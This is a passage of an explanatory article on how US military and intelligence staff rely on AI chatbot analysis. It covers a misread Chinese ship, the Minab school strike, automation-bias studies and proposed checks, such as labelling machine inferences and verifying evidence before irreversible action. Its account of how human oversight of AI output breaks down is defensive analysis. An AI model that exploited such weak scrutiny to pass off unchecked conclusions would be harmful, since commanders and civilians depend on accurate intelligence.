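Neither 2015 directive was written with chatbots in mind, but a duty to describe one's methods would seem to include disclosing that a chatbot did the analysis. A framework issued in October 2024 under President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 explicitly prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum.

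Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, criticised that decision when they asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, in which they argue that strong standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, and a more realistic aim is to help readers find errors quickly.

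There are also few people to enforce any standard. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single set of rules for verifying their output. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff about those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

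### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how well trained or tested the adviser was said to be.

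The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and how the adviser was described.

This curve is worrying for a military that has just given AI to more than a million people, because a short training course could move someone from too much distrust to too much trust. It may also explain why several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without enough scrutiny. People can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it fails. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and an experienced analyst might behave differently.

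In an older experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor the instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that gave alerts and advice. When the computer gave no alert about a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

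Having more people review a report helps only if they each check the evidence. If three people check it independently and each accepts a wrong answer 65% of the time, the error gets past all three 27% of the time (0.65³). If the second and third rely on the first person's report, the rate stays at 65%, however many more officers read it. In the ship case, the commanders trusted a colleague's report and apparently didn't know that a machine had drawn the conclusion, so automation bias in the strict sense can explain only the analyst's mistake.

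Research on language models supports this. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a Wharton School study in which people relied on a chatbot's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In one of the study's experiments, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found that having a chatbot raised people's accuracy on reasoning puzzles by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. With effects of that size, a chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, which helps explain why people keep using one. Average accuracy is a poor measure, however, when a single wrong answer can send armed people to a ship.

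The same article quotes a Princeton study in which ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot affected people much as one-sided evidence does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An analyst who already suspects a ship could therefore become more confident after consulting a chatbot without being any more likely to be right. None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts on real reports. The Pentagon needs such a study more than any other, and could run one fairly cheaply by slipping known errors into AI summaries during exercises and counting how many reach a commander.

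### The case for speed and the case for delay

The best argument for these tools is that there is too much material for people to read. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that in the war with Iran, AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data far faster than any person could and flagged possible targets. Much of that data would otherwise have gone unread.

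Suppose analysts receive 10,000 ship manifests, and ten of the ships are carrying nuclear parts. A chatbot flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags about 109 ships, nine of which are carrying nuclear parts. The chatbot is very useful, because reading 109 manifests closely is feasible and reading 10,000 may not be. But any one flagged ship has about an 8% chance of carrying nuclear parts, so a flag justifies only a closer look at the manifest.

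The CIA was already using AI in this limited way before chatbots became common. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director for analysis, told Fortune (2024) that software alerted analysts outside working hours when something needed their attention. The alert could not describe what had happened, because that was classified, so the analyst had to come in and look. This rule was meant to protect secrecy, but it also meant that a person read the original material and drew the conclusions.

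AI might also catch warnings that people miss. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators of the missile strike on the Minab school found two main failures: nobody acted on an analyst's note, and computer systems did not exchange information. Software that searched every database for notes about a target might well have found the analyst's note.

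Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say people were at fault. Air Force Times reports preliminary findings that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The two explanations could both be partly right, since people can leave old information in a database and software can then turn it into coordinates much faster than before. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

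Checking 1,000 targets is more manageable than it sounds. At half an hour each, it would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Planners had presumably also chosen many of the targets before the war, when they had time to look at a recent satellite picture.

The value of waiting depends on what happens if the report is wrong. If seizing a real nuclear shipment is worth $B$ and boarding an innocent ship costs $C$, boarding makes sense only when the probability $p$ that the report is true satisfies

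$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a confrontation with China would be nine times as bad as letting the shipment through, $p$ has to be above 90%. Few reports from a single source deserve that much confidence, whoever wrote them.

Officials could also have spent several hours examining the manifest without losing the chance to board, unless the ship was about to enter a port or another country's waters. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 620 kilometres in a day, and the US Navy can find it again. The pressure to act quickly seems to have come partly from habit. According to Știrile ProTV, some older intelligence officials, including supporters of the technology, think AI has pushed analysts to produce and distribute reports faster.

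### Checks that fit into a few minutes

Other decisions do have to be made within minutes, as when a radar operator sees an aircraft approaching. Four checks could help then, and they differ in how long they take and what they catch.

| Check | Time it takes | The Chinese ship | The Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the last observation | Seconds | Little help | Would probably have shown that the target data were old |
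| Label on each machine inference | Seconds | Would have shown commanders which claim to check | No help if people supplied the bad data |
| Link to the original evidence | Minutes | Would probably have exposed the error | Useful if it led to the analyst's note or a recent picture |
| Second independent source | Minutes to days | Very likely to have exposed the error | A recent satellite picture would probably have been enough |

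Dates and labels should be compulsory because they take a busy reader almost no time to read, but both are easy to do badly. The date has to show when someone last observed the place, not when a computer last exported the file. A label such as "AI-assisted" at the top of a document will soon appear on every document and become meaningless. It would be better to mark the specific sentences that a machine inferred and no person has checked.

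Before an irreversible action, someone who didn't write the report should open the linked evidence and find the line that supports the claim. With a manifest, this might take five minutes. If they can't find the line, they should treat the claim as unsupported, however confidently it is worded.

Another chatbot's reading of the same manifest isn't a second source. Even agreement between the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces could mislead if they all use the same few AI models, as HeadTopics predicts in its summary. For the ship, a photograph of the cargo or the records of the port that loaded it would have been far better. Finding such a source can take days, so when minutes matter, people can use one only if they have arranged access beforehand.

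Missile warning shows that this is possible. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack in the same format as a real warning. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and recognised the alarm as false within minutes. They could do this because the sensors were independent of the computer that produced the warning and the officers already knew how to reach them.

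It also helps to tie the check to the last reversible step. Launching aircraft while someone reads the manifest is reasonable, because aircraft can turn back. Boarding can't be undone, so a rule could bar it until a named officer has seen the original evidence. In the ship case, officials checked at about this point, but as far as anyone has reported, no rule required it, and they could as easily have checked an hour later.

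Keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that information is checked well. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system correctly recorded that it was climbing. The crew shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They could have checked whether it was descending by reading its altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart, which would have taken less than a minute.
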